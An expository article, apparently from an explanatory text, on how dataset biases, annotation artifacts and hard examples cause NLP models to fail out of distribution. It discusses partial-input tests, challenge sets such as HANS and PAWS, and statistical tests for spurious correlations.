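# Dataset bias and hard examples as causes of out-of-distribution failure in NLP models

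## What do "out-of-distribution", "dataset bias" and "hard example" mean?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, including translating text, answering questions about it and sorting it into categories. Researchers compare NLP models on benchmarks, which are collections of examples with known answers, split into one part for training a model and another for testing it. A model that does well on a benchmark's test part often does much worse on text from another source. Researchers commonly attribute this to patterns that predict the right answer in one dataset but not elsewhere, and to examples that are harder than most of those the model was trained on.

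Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives a pair with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The correct label is "entailment", but a program can get it right without working out who paid whom, by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. If the two nouns in the premise are swapped, giving "The actor was paid by the judge", this rule still answers "entailment", which is now wrong. A test containing only pairs like the first could not distinguish a program that uses the word-overlap rule from one that understands the passive voice.

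### Training and test distributions

Most models in this literature learn in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict parts of a large amount of unlabelled text, such as masked words. In fine-tuning, it trains further on labelled examples of one task. Google researchers published BERT in 2018 and pre-trained it on 16 gigabytes of text. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned it on MultiNLI (MNLI), a crowdsourced set of about 393,000 NLI pairs. BERT learns most of its English in pre-training, but it is trained on the label "entailment" only in fine-tuning.

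An in-distribution (ID) test uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song et al., 2023) writes the OOD condition as P_train ≠ P_test, where P gives the probability of each combination of text and label. Almost any change satisfies this condition, and the paper acknowledges that the field lacks a standard definition of an OOD example. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2023) sorts OOD test data into three kinds: text from another domain, such as Amazon reviews for a model trained on Wikipedia; text that an attacker has altered, for instance with misspellings; and examples that remove or reverse a known bias of the training set. A challenge set is a test set on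 which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. The two that come up most often below are HANS, for NLI, and PAWS, for recognising paraphrases.

For a fine-tuned model, "the training data" in these definitions normally means the labelled examples. Out-of-distribution inputs are harder to identify for large language models, because their pre-training text is so broad that little can be assumed to fall outside it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model trained from scratch on GPT-4-written stories, which should contain no typing errors, and testing it on copies of such stories with errors added.

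### Dataset bias, shortcuts and minority examples

A dataset bias is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset but does not hold for the task in general. A shortcut is a prediction rule that a model bases on such a pattern. Not every model trained on a biased dataset learns the shortcut.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the difference with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape. At least three features could have been used to classify the training pictures correctly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.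 The network had learned to use position. A convolutional network could not have learned that shortcut, because it processes every part of a picture in the same way.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on the training data and on an ID test but fails on an OOD test, so an ID score alone is not enough to detect one. The link between position and label in the toy pictures is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between an input feature and the label that does not hold across the distributions of interest. People decide which distributions are of interest, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder.

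Training examples that contradict a shortcut are called minority examples. For the word-overlap rule in MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 261 such training pairs, compared with 2,158 that fit the rule. Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailment pairs in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise. On either count, minority examples make up less than 0.2% of the training set.

Some of them are also weak evidence against the rule. Of the 261 pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can fit those pairs by learning a second shortcut (predict contradiction when only the premise has a negation) and keep the first for everything else.

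### Hard examples

A hard example is one that a given model or human tends to get wrong. Researchers measure hardness in different ways. In *On the Robustness of Question Rewriting Systems to Questions of Varying Hardness*, Ye, Ng and Han (2023) study systems that turn a question from the middle of a conversation ("When did she leave?") into one that makes sense on its own. They grade each question by the discrepancy between it and its rewrite, then have people annotate how hard the questions are to rewrite. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measure difficulty without using human opinion. They apply item response theory, a method from educational testing, to the answers of thousands of language models, and estimate each question's difficulty from which models answer it correctly.

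Text-based measures, human ratings and model-based scores may pick out different examples as hard. An example can also be hard and involve a dataset bias. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy on a sample of HANS, compared with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman had reported for MNLI, so examples designed to expose a shortcut can be harder for people as well as for models.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

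Both causes fit into one piece of arithmetic. Divide the possible examples into groups. Let q(g) be the share of a test that belongs to group g, and a(g) the model's accuracy on that group. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g q(g)\,a(g)$$

This is only the rule for averaging averages, but it separates what the test consists of from how well the model does on each part, which a single score combines. The set-up comes from the literature on distribution shift. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) write the training and test distributions as mixtures of the same domains with different weights.

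Two invented examples show how a score can fall while the model stays exactly as it was.

| Invented case | First group | Second group | Shares in ID test | ID accuracy | Shares in OOD test | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | fits the shortcut, 95% correct | contradicts it, 40% correct | 95 / 5 | 92.25% | 50 / 50 | 67.5% |
| Hardness | easy, 95% correct | hard, 60% correct | 80 / 20 | 88% | 40 / 60 | 74% |

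In the bias case, the ID score is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9225, and an even mix gives 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.675. In the hardness case, the corresponding scores are 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88 and 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.74. With two groups, the drop equals the change in one group's share multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the groups. This is 0.45 × 0.55, or 24.75 points, for bias and 0.40 × 0.35, or 14 points, for hardness.

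The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the second group's accuracy is low for different reasons. In the bias case, the model applies a rule that works on the first group but fails on the second. In the hardness case, the second group requires more than the model can do. Readers cannot tell which has happened from the overall scores, or even from the accuracies by group.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) splits MNLI into six groups, one for each combination of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word such as "never". Negation words are associated with contradiction in this dataset because of how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. The smallest group, entailment with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. A BERT model fine-tuned in the standard way scored 82.5% on average and 65.7%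 on its worst group. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so changing the proportions of the groups could not push it below 65.7%, as long as the examples within each group stayed of the same kind. In training, the same model had reached 99.9% on its worst group, so it had fitted those examples but still did badly on new ones of the same kind.

### What the formula leaves out

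If a group is absent from training, the formula still holds, but an ID test contains no examples from which to estimate a(g). Koh and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, domain generalization, in which the test groups are new. For example, a model may train on tissue slides from some hospitals and be tested on slides from another. In subpopulation shift, every test group also occurs in training and only the proportions change. Their text example is a set of online comments in which some demographic groups are a minority. *Change is Hard* (2023) likewise lists spurious correlations and attributes missing from training as different types of shift. The distinction is not sharp, since a group may be present in training but very rare.

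*OoD-Bench* (Nanyang Ye et al., 2021) turns a similar distinction into two measurable quantities, diversity shift and correlation shift. Diversity shift means that the test data contains new kinds of input, as when a model trained on cartoons is tested on photographs. Correlation shift means that the link between a feature and the label changes. For example, in a set of red and green handwritten digits, a colour that goes with one label in training goes with the other in the test.

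Formally, let z be a feature that does not determine the label, with probability p(z) in training and q(z) in the test (q here is a distribution over feature values). Let S be the values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T the values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

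Diversity shift and correlation shift both run from 0 to 1. If z is the genre of a text and the whole test comes from a genre that training never included, diversity shift is 1. We can illustrate correlation shift by adding numbers to the invented bias case. There are two labels, and half of all pairs have high word overlap, in both training and test. In training, 95% of the high-overlap pairs are entailments and 95% of the low-overlap pairs are not. In the test, overlap is unrelated to the label. The integral becomes a sum over two values, which gives a correlation shift of 0.45, and diversity shift is 0.

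In the invented hardness case, easy and hard examples occur in both distributions, so nothing falls in S. If the labels are spread in the same way among the hard examples in training and test, nothing changes in T either. Both measures are then 0, although accuracy has fallen by 14 points. The two kinds of shift in *OoD-Bench* therefore do not correspond to the two causes. Correlation shift matches dataset bias fairly well, but diversity shift is about novelty, and a familiar kind of example can be hard. The paper's own measurements also use only image datasets.

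Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do account for hardness. Their method splits a drop in performance into three terms using a "shared" distribution, which puts most of its weight on inputs common in both training and test. The first term compares the training inputs with the shared inputs, and measures the drop due to more examples that are familiar but harder. The second keeps the shared inputs fixed and measures the drop due to a changed relation between input and label. The third compares the shared inputs with the test inputs, and measures the drop due to examples that were rare or unseen in training. In one of their cases, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict employment scored 70% there and 61% in Maryland. They tested the method on census tables and satellite images, so its usefulness for text has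 not yet been shown.

Even this split depends on the choice of shared distribution. With the default used by Cai and colleagues, the 14 points in the invented hardness case divide into 5.6 for "familiar but harder" and 8.4 for "rare or unseen", although both groups were well represented in training. Cai and colleagues warn that how the points divide between those two terms may not mean much.

The bias case depends even more on how the analyst describes the input. If the input is the full text of the premise and hypothesis, a given pair has the same label in training and test, so the entire 24.75-point drop counts as a change in the inputs. The entire drop counts instead as a change in the relation between feature and label if the analyst describes each pair only by its word overlap.

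## How do we know that NLP benchmarks contain shortcuts?

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of test that researchers ran between about 2017 and 2019. In partial-input tests, which provide evidence about a dataset, researchers give a model only part of each example, such as an NLI hypothesis without its premise, and check whether it still does better than guessing. The other kind uses challenge sets, which keep the input whole and provide evidence about a trained model.

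### Partial-input tests

An NLI label describes how two sentences relate to each other, so one sentence alone should not be enough to predict it. A hypothesis-only model is an ordinary classifier that trains on hypotheses and labels and never receives a premise. In the version that *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes, a pre-trained model called ELECTRA turns the hypothesis into a list of numbers z, and a final layer computes

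$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(Uz + c)$$

Here U and c are numbers that the model learns, and the softmax function turns the result into three probabilities, one for each label. Training raises the probability of the correct label. If the model does better on held-out examples than a rule that always predicts the most common label, the hypotheses must contain information about the labels.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) ran this test with fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text. They tried it on MultiNLI and on SNLI, an older set of about 550,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions. FastText labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

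*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) did the same with a neural network on ten datasets. The model reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets, and no better on the other four.

In the Story Cloze task, a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. Cai, Tu and Gimpel had already shown in 2017 that the story was hardly necessary. Gururangan and colleagues report that models trained on the endings alone matched the best systems of the time. Poliak and colleagues add that sentence length, sentiment and negation were enough for high accuracy.

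In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied the test to question answering. They kept each model's design unchanged but corrupted its data, either by pairing passages with random questions or by replacing the passage with random text that still contained the candidate answers. The table compares some of their results with the NLI scores. The SNLI and MultiNLI rows come from Gururangan et al., and the rows for SPR and SICK, two smaller NLI datasets, come from Poliak et al. "Guessing" means always giving the most common label in the NLI rows and choosing a candidate at random in the others.

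| Dataset | What the model got | Partial-input score | Guessing | Full-input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | hypothesis | 67.0% | 34.3% | 86.5% |
| MultiNLI | hypothesis | 53.9% | 35.4% | 77.0% |
| SPR | hypothesis | 86.6% | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| SICK | hypothesis | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| Children's Book Test (names) | question | 50.6% | 10% | 74.9% |
| Who-did-What | passage | 52.2% | about 29% | 67.0% |
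| CNN | passage | 38.3% | about 4% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD | question | 4.0 F1 | – | 79.1 F1 |
| SQuAD | passage | 14.8 F1 | – | 79.1 F1 |

F1 measures how well the words of the predicted answer match those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, does well on the test because a model has to pick its answer out of the passage. Kaushik and Lipton also praise the CNN dataset, which replaces the names in each news story with neutral codes. They suspect that models do well on Who-did-What without the question because the models memorise facts about particular people.

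Some of their comparisons reveal more about the model than about the data. On one of the twenty bAbI tasks, which use short stories generated from templates, a model given the wrong questions scored 60%, while the same kind of model given the right ones scored 39%. A model given both the story and the right question can always ignore the question, so the 39% mainly shows that training went badly.

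### How crowd workers' habits produced the cues

The makers of SNLI and MultiNLI paid crowd workers to write the hypotheses. A worker saw a premise and wrote three sentences about it: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Someone who does this many times a day will develop routines, and Gururangan and colleagues found traces of them, which they call annotation artifacts. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information,

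$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

which is zero if a word and a label occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. They also added 100 to every count, so that very rare words would not dominate the ranking.

Entailed hypotheses tended to contain generic words, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar, and vague quantities such as "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, workers added details that the premise left open, such as "tall", "favorite" or a clause giving a reason. For contradictions, they used negation ("nobody", "no", "never") or a situation that ruled out the one in the premise, such as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo caption. In the SNLI counts of Poliak and colleagues, all 52 hypotheses containing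 "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The SNLI guidelines gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral one. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

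A classifier scores 54% on MultiNLI by combining many weak cues, and no single word accounts for much of that score. Of the five words most closely tied to contradiction, the most common occurs in only 7.6% of contradictions. Deleting a short list of suspicious words would therefore not remove the dataset's shortcuts.

The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers often wrote an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise. This would also explain part of the word-overlap pattern. Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise in 8.8% of SNLI's entailed pairs, but in only 0.2% of the others. McCoy and colleagues found a similar imbalance across several genres of text in MNLI, and they expect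 it in any NLI dataset that crowd workers write this way.

Similar problems turn up outside NLI. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, a survey by Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), lists studies of annotation artifacts in machine translation, toxicity detection and coreference resolution (working out which words refer to the same thing).

### What follows from a partial-input score

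When a model scores well using only one part of the input, that part predicts the label, but the link is not necessarily a flaw in the data. SPR hypotheses state that someone or something in an event had a certain property, and the hypothesis-only model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign. It may have learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is true. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different category of dataset bias, one that is not strictly wrong but makes the premise unnecessary.

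In another of their datasets, FN+, the cue was grammaticality, and it was plainly an accident. The dataset's makers created hypotheses by automatically replacing words, and bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences. In samples of 50, 88% of the hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

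A low score from a hypothesis-only model does not rule out shortcuts that depend on both sentences. The model learned nothing useful from SICK, but according to Gururangan and colleagues, Lai and Hockenmaier had already shown in 2014 that word overlap between the two sentences was highly predictive in that dataset. A model that gets only one of the sentences cannot measure overlap. For the same reason, a hypothesis-only test of MNLI could not have found the word-overlap shortcut.

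The model may also be too weak to find a cue. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test in which a system must choose which of two unstated assumptions makes an argument work. A language model that compared only the wording of the two assumptions did no better than chance on the test set, and some of the neural models failed too. The paper concluded that a system could not solve the task from the words alone.

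Two years later BERT reached 77%, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, attribute this result entirely to statistical cues in the dataset, which earlier models had missed. They used their analysis of the cues to build an adversarial version of the data, and every model they tried on it scored at chance.

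Even when a dataset contains a cue, a model that receives the whole input may not rely on it. Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs of reliance by splitting each test set into "Easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "Hard" examples, which it had not. They tested three models that used both the premise and the hypothesis. The best of them, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

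They conclude that the models owe most of their success to the Easy examples. This is true but not very informative, because 67% of the SNLI test set is Easy. Easy examples contribute 0.67 × 93.4, or about 63 of DIIN's 86.5 points, but a model with the same overall accuracy that was equally good on both parts would still get 58 points from them. The gap of about 21 points between DIIN's accuracy on the Easy and Hard examples is better evidence. DIIN did more than reproduce fastText's answers, since that would have given it a score of zero on the Hard part. It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from misleading cues, because the Hard examples may also be more difficult in other ways.

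These experiments are from 2018, but SNLI and MultiNLI still contain the same sentences, so models trained on them today are exposed to the same cues. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) points out that a test set from the same source as the training set also contains these cues, which makes scores on it too high. It recommends also testing models on other datasets.

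### How researchers built challenge sets

HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, tests three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before. The lexical overlap heuristic is the word-overlap rule described in the previous section. The subsequence heuristic also requires the hypothesis to appear in the premise as an unbroken run of words, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". The constituent heuristic also requires that run to be a grammatical unit of the premise, as in "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". The correct label for both pairs is "non-entailment".

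Each of the three heuristics has ten sentence templates, five on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails. One template has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. A program filled each template 1,000 times, which makes 30,000 examples. The nouns and verbs combine plausibly in any order, so a model could not find the answer by rejecting absurd hypotheses. Each verb occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

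*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests whether a model can identify when two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training set for this task was Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs use exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Training on QQP therefore does little to teach a model to use word order.

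A program produced counterexamples by labelling each word in a sentence with its type, such as adjective or place name, and rearranging words of the same type. "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" A language model scored how natural each rearranged sentence was, and the program kept the best one if it scored close to the original.

Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning, so the researchers produced true paraphrases by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which often changes the word order but not the meaning. Five people then judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

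*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced AddSent, a method that changes SQuAD paragraphs by adding a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", chose "Central Park" as a fake answer, and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

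AddSent tries up to five such sentences and keeps the one that lowers the model's score the most, so it measures the worst case. A milder version, AddOneSent, adds one of them at random.

| Model and training data | Ordinary test | Challenge set | Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 84% | HANS, heuristic right | 95–99% |
| BERT, MNLI | 84% | HANS, heuristic wrong | 4–16% |
| Decomposable attention, MNLI | 72% | HANS, heuristic wrong | 1–3% |
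| BERT, QQP | 90.5% | PAWS, Quora part | 33.5% |
| Average of 16 models, SQuAD | 75.4 F1 | AddSent | 36.4 F1 |
| BiDAF ensemble, SQuAD | 80.0 F1 | AddOneSent | 46.9 F1 |

The pattern of BERT's errors on HANS is more informative than its overall accuracy, which is about 55% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. BERT was almost always right when the heuristic worked and almost always wrong when it didn't, whereas a model that guessed would be right about half the time in both cases. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but their accuracy was similar on the entailment cases (75%) and the others (77%).

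The PAWS result fits the same explanation. About 31% of the pairs in the Quora part are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%, close to BERT's 33.5%. In the SQuAD experiments, when one of the four main models got a question wrong that it had previously got right, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People's scores fell much less than the models' did, from 92.6 to 89.2 F1 with AddOneSent.

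Jia and Liang's result also shows that a dataset can do well on partial-input tests and still contain shortcuts. SQuAD was among the best of the datasets that Kaushik and Lipton tested, but models trained on it could do well by looking for a sentence that shared words with the question. Partial-input tests miss this shortcut because it needs both the question and the passage.

All the models in this table date from 2018 or earlier. A newer model may handle a challenge set quite differently, although the cues in a dataset stay the same until someone edits it. By 2020, Tu and colleagues had tested newer pre-trained models on HANS and PAWS.

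### Shortcuts or unfamiliar sentences?

A model might also score low on a challenge set because it has never learned to read the kinds of sentences the set contains. For example, HANS includes sentences such as "The senators paid in the office danced", which are grammatical but rare in ordinary text. A model that can't read them might answer "entailment" by default, which is the same error a shortcut would cause.

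Researchers can try to tell whether a model fails because of its design or its training data by retraining it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to MNLI, an increase of about 8%. BERT then reached 100% on every part of HANS, with no loss on MNLI. Its design therefore allowed it to solve HANS, but it could have done so by memorising the 30 templates. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment five times, each time leaving six templates out of training and testing the model on those.

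| Template left out of training (heuristic wrong) | BERT, MNLI only | BERT, MNLI plus other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 100% |
| Relative clause, lexical overlap | 18% | 84% |
| "The senators paid in the office danced" | 0% | 7% |
| Conjunctions, lexical overlap | 39% | 8% |
| Passives | 0% | 0% |

The improvement on swapped subjects and objects is good evidence of a shortcut. BERT had never seen that template, but it got every case right after other examples taught it that high overlap does not guarantee entailment. Other researchers had found that the same BERT model was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which suggests that it could already tell subjects from objects. But the added examples also made the model more familiar with the vocabulary and style of HANS, so the test does not completely isolate the shortcut.

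Unfamiliarity remains a plausible explanation for the errors on "The senators paid in the office danced", because the other templates helped so little. The fall on conjunctions suggests that a model can drop one shortcut and pick up another from the new examples. Leaving the passives on which "entailment" is correct out of the added data reduced BERT's accuracy on them from 100% to 0%, probably because every passive premise in that data was labeled "non-entailment".

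McCoy's group also tested BERT on sentences from outside HANS. These sentences contained comparisons (such as "more nasty than") and were often implausible. After the retraining, BERT's accuracy on the cases where the overlap heuristic fails rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

The PAWS experiments also had mixed results. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs from Quora to the training data, BERT's accuracy on the Quora part of PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its score on QQP stayed at 90.5%. A model that only counted words and word pairs gained one point, as expected, because it has almost no access to word order.

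The PAWS paper tested how well DIIN transfers between kinds of text, using a measure that combines precision and recall across all decision thresholds. Without any PAWS training data, DIIN scored 46.0 on the Wikipedia part of PAWS. Training on the Quora pairs raised this to 70.5, and training on the Wikipedia pairs raised it to 92.9. Some of what the model learned about word order carried over to new text, but training on the same kind of text as the test set also helped a good deal.

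Jia and Liang found much less transfer. They retrained BiDAF, a reading comprehension model, on paragraphs with distracting sentences added, and its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4 F1. They then moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used different fake answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid the usual fake answers. A high score on a challenge set can therefore be as misleading as a high score on an ordinary test if the model has trained on examples made in the same way.

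### Looking for shortcuts that nobody has guessed

Researchers can only build a challenge set for a shortcut they already suspect. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to automate the search for shortcuts. Their method first uses BERT's attention weights to list the words that most influence a model's predictions. It then compares the lists for two datasets on the same task and flags a word as a possible shortcut if it matters in only one of them. For example, "good" should matter in reviews of any kind, but "Spielberg" can only be useful in film reviews.

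This comparison also flags words that are not shortcuts, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews. The last step therefore replaces each flagged word with close synonyms and checks whether accuracy changes. In one product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned a negative prediction into a positive one, although the complaint was the same. Some replacements are less close, such as "iPod" for "iPhone", which are different products.

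The method works mainly on single words. It can find that a model relies too heavily on "bread", but a list of influential words would not reveal the shortcut that HANS tests for, because that shortcut is not tied to any particular word. The paper also acknowledges that researchers disagree about how far BERT's weights explain its predictions.

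## When is a correlation in a dataset spurious?

Most people would call the link between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI spurious. The word "amazing" in film reviews is a harder case. Its meaning links it to positive reviews, but a program that relied on it would misread "The trailer was amazing, the film wasn't". In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) find that some NLP researchers use "spurious" for correlations that exist for no good reason, some for correlations that fail in new contexts, and some for every correlation between a single word and a label. The correlation for "cat" is spurious under all three definitions, while the one for "amazing" is clearly spurious only under the last.

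### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defend the strictest definition in *Competency Problems*, counting any correlation between a single feature and a label as spurious in language understanding tasks. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input, such as the presence of a word, makes any label more likely than another. With two labels, this means that p(y | x) = 0.5 for every word x. They argue that language understanding tasks are competency problems because negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse what any word contributes, and a competent reader would not choose a label from one word alone. They accept that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, and that someone who only wants to sort reviews should use this correlation. But they attribute it to how often people use the word, and think a test of understanding should exclude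 it.

People who build datasets can break this condition without meaning to. Suppose that 1,000 draft reviews contain "amazing" and that half of them are positive. Someone who finds the negative ones odd rejects each with probability r and draws a new review instead. Among the accepted reviews that contain the word, the share of positive ones is then

$$p = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If r is 1/3, about 333 negative reviews remain alongside the 500 positive ones, and the positive share rises from 50% to 60%. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result resembles what annotators' habits produce, not that annotators work this way. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 60%. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ, but not if they all follow the same instructions.

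Editing examples can also strengthen spurious correlations. Researchers sometimes ask people to change an example just enough to give it a different label. In the talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, He (2022) compared a set of NLI pairs before and after such edits. Among pairs with a negation word, the share of contradictions rose from 52% to 66%. Among pairs with more than 90% word overlap, the share of entailments rose from 66% to 77%. Adding "not" is an easy way to produce a contradiction, so the editors probably repeated the habits of the original writers.

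Gardner and colleagues detect these correlations with a standard z-test. If a word occurs n times, and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a given label, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here p₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative, which is 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with SNLI's three. The denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. A word that occurs with one of two labels 60% of the time has z = 0.1/0.025 = 4 if n is 400, but only z = 0.1/0.1 = 1 if n is 25. Chance alone produces a z of at least 1 about 16% of the time, and a z of at least 4 about three times in 100,000.

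Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, so they used a stricter threshold, a z of about 5. With two labels, a word that appears with one label 60% of the time would have to occur a little over 600 times to reach this threshold, while a word that occurred a million times would need to appear with that label only 50.25% of the time. A high z is therefore strong evidence that a correlation exists, but the correlation may be tiny. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, but they would be far down a list ranked by pointwise mutual information.

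Gardner and colleagues also tested whether a model learns these weaker correlations. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a pre-trained model, on SNLI and gave it single words, once as a premise with an empty hypothesis and once as a hypothesis with an empty premise. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unlike real examples, though, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

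*UNMASK* (2026) describes a z-test that uses real examples in which a suspected cue is present but the correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. If a model predicts the usual label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, it probably relies on the cue.

Even Gardner and colleagues make exceptions to their rule. They also applied the z-test to a grammar task, in which a system decides whether a phrase belongs to a verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or to a noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). The combination of "have" and "of" almost always had the same label. They do not count this as an artifact, because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or unusual phrases. The exception is sensible, but making it required knowledge of English that the z-test does not provide.

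### Informative words and words that change the label

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) asks what separates harmless correlations from harmful ones. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. A z-test treats the two words alike. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" keeps the sentence positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. A label is invariant to a feature if changing that feature alone never changes the label. Eisenstein thinks researchers should focus on features that are informative about the label even though the label is invariant to them.

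His toy model contains only sentences about pizza or sushi, each positive or negative. Positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two kinds each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, then 80% of pizza sentences are positive. In a town that prefers sushi, α might be −0.6, and only 20% of pizza sentences would be positive. "Delicious" is a safer cue than "pizza" because tastes vary far more than word meanings. It would still mislead a model on text full of phrases like "wasn't delicious".

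A word can also affect the label without being informative. Suppose half of the positive sentences contain "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones contain "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" is then equally common in positive and negative sentences, so its z is about zero, but swapping it for "disappointing" reverses the label every time. This balance requires people to use negation exactly half the time, which they don't, so nearly every word in a real dataset will be somewhat informative, even if nobody involved was biased. Eisenstein concludes that researchers can identify the dangerous correlations only if they know something about the task.

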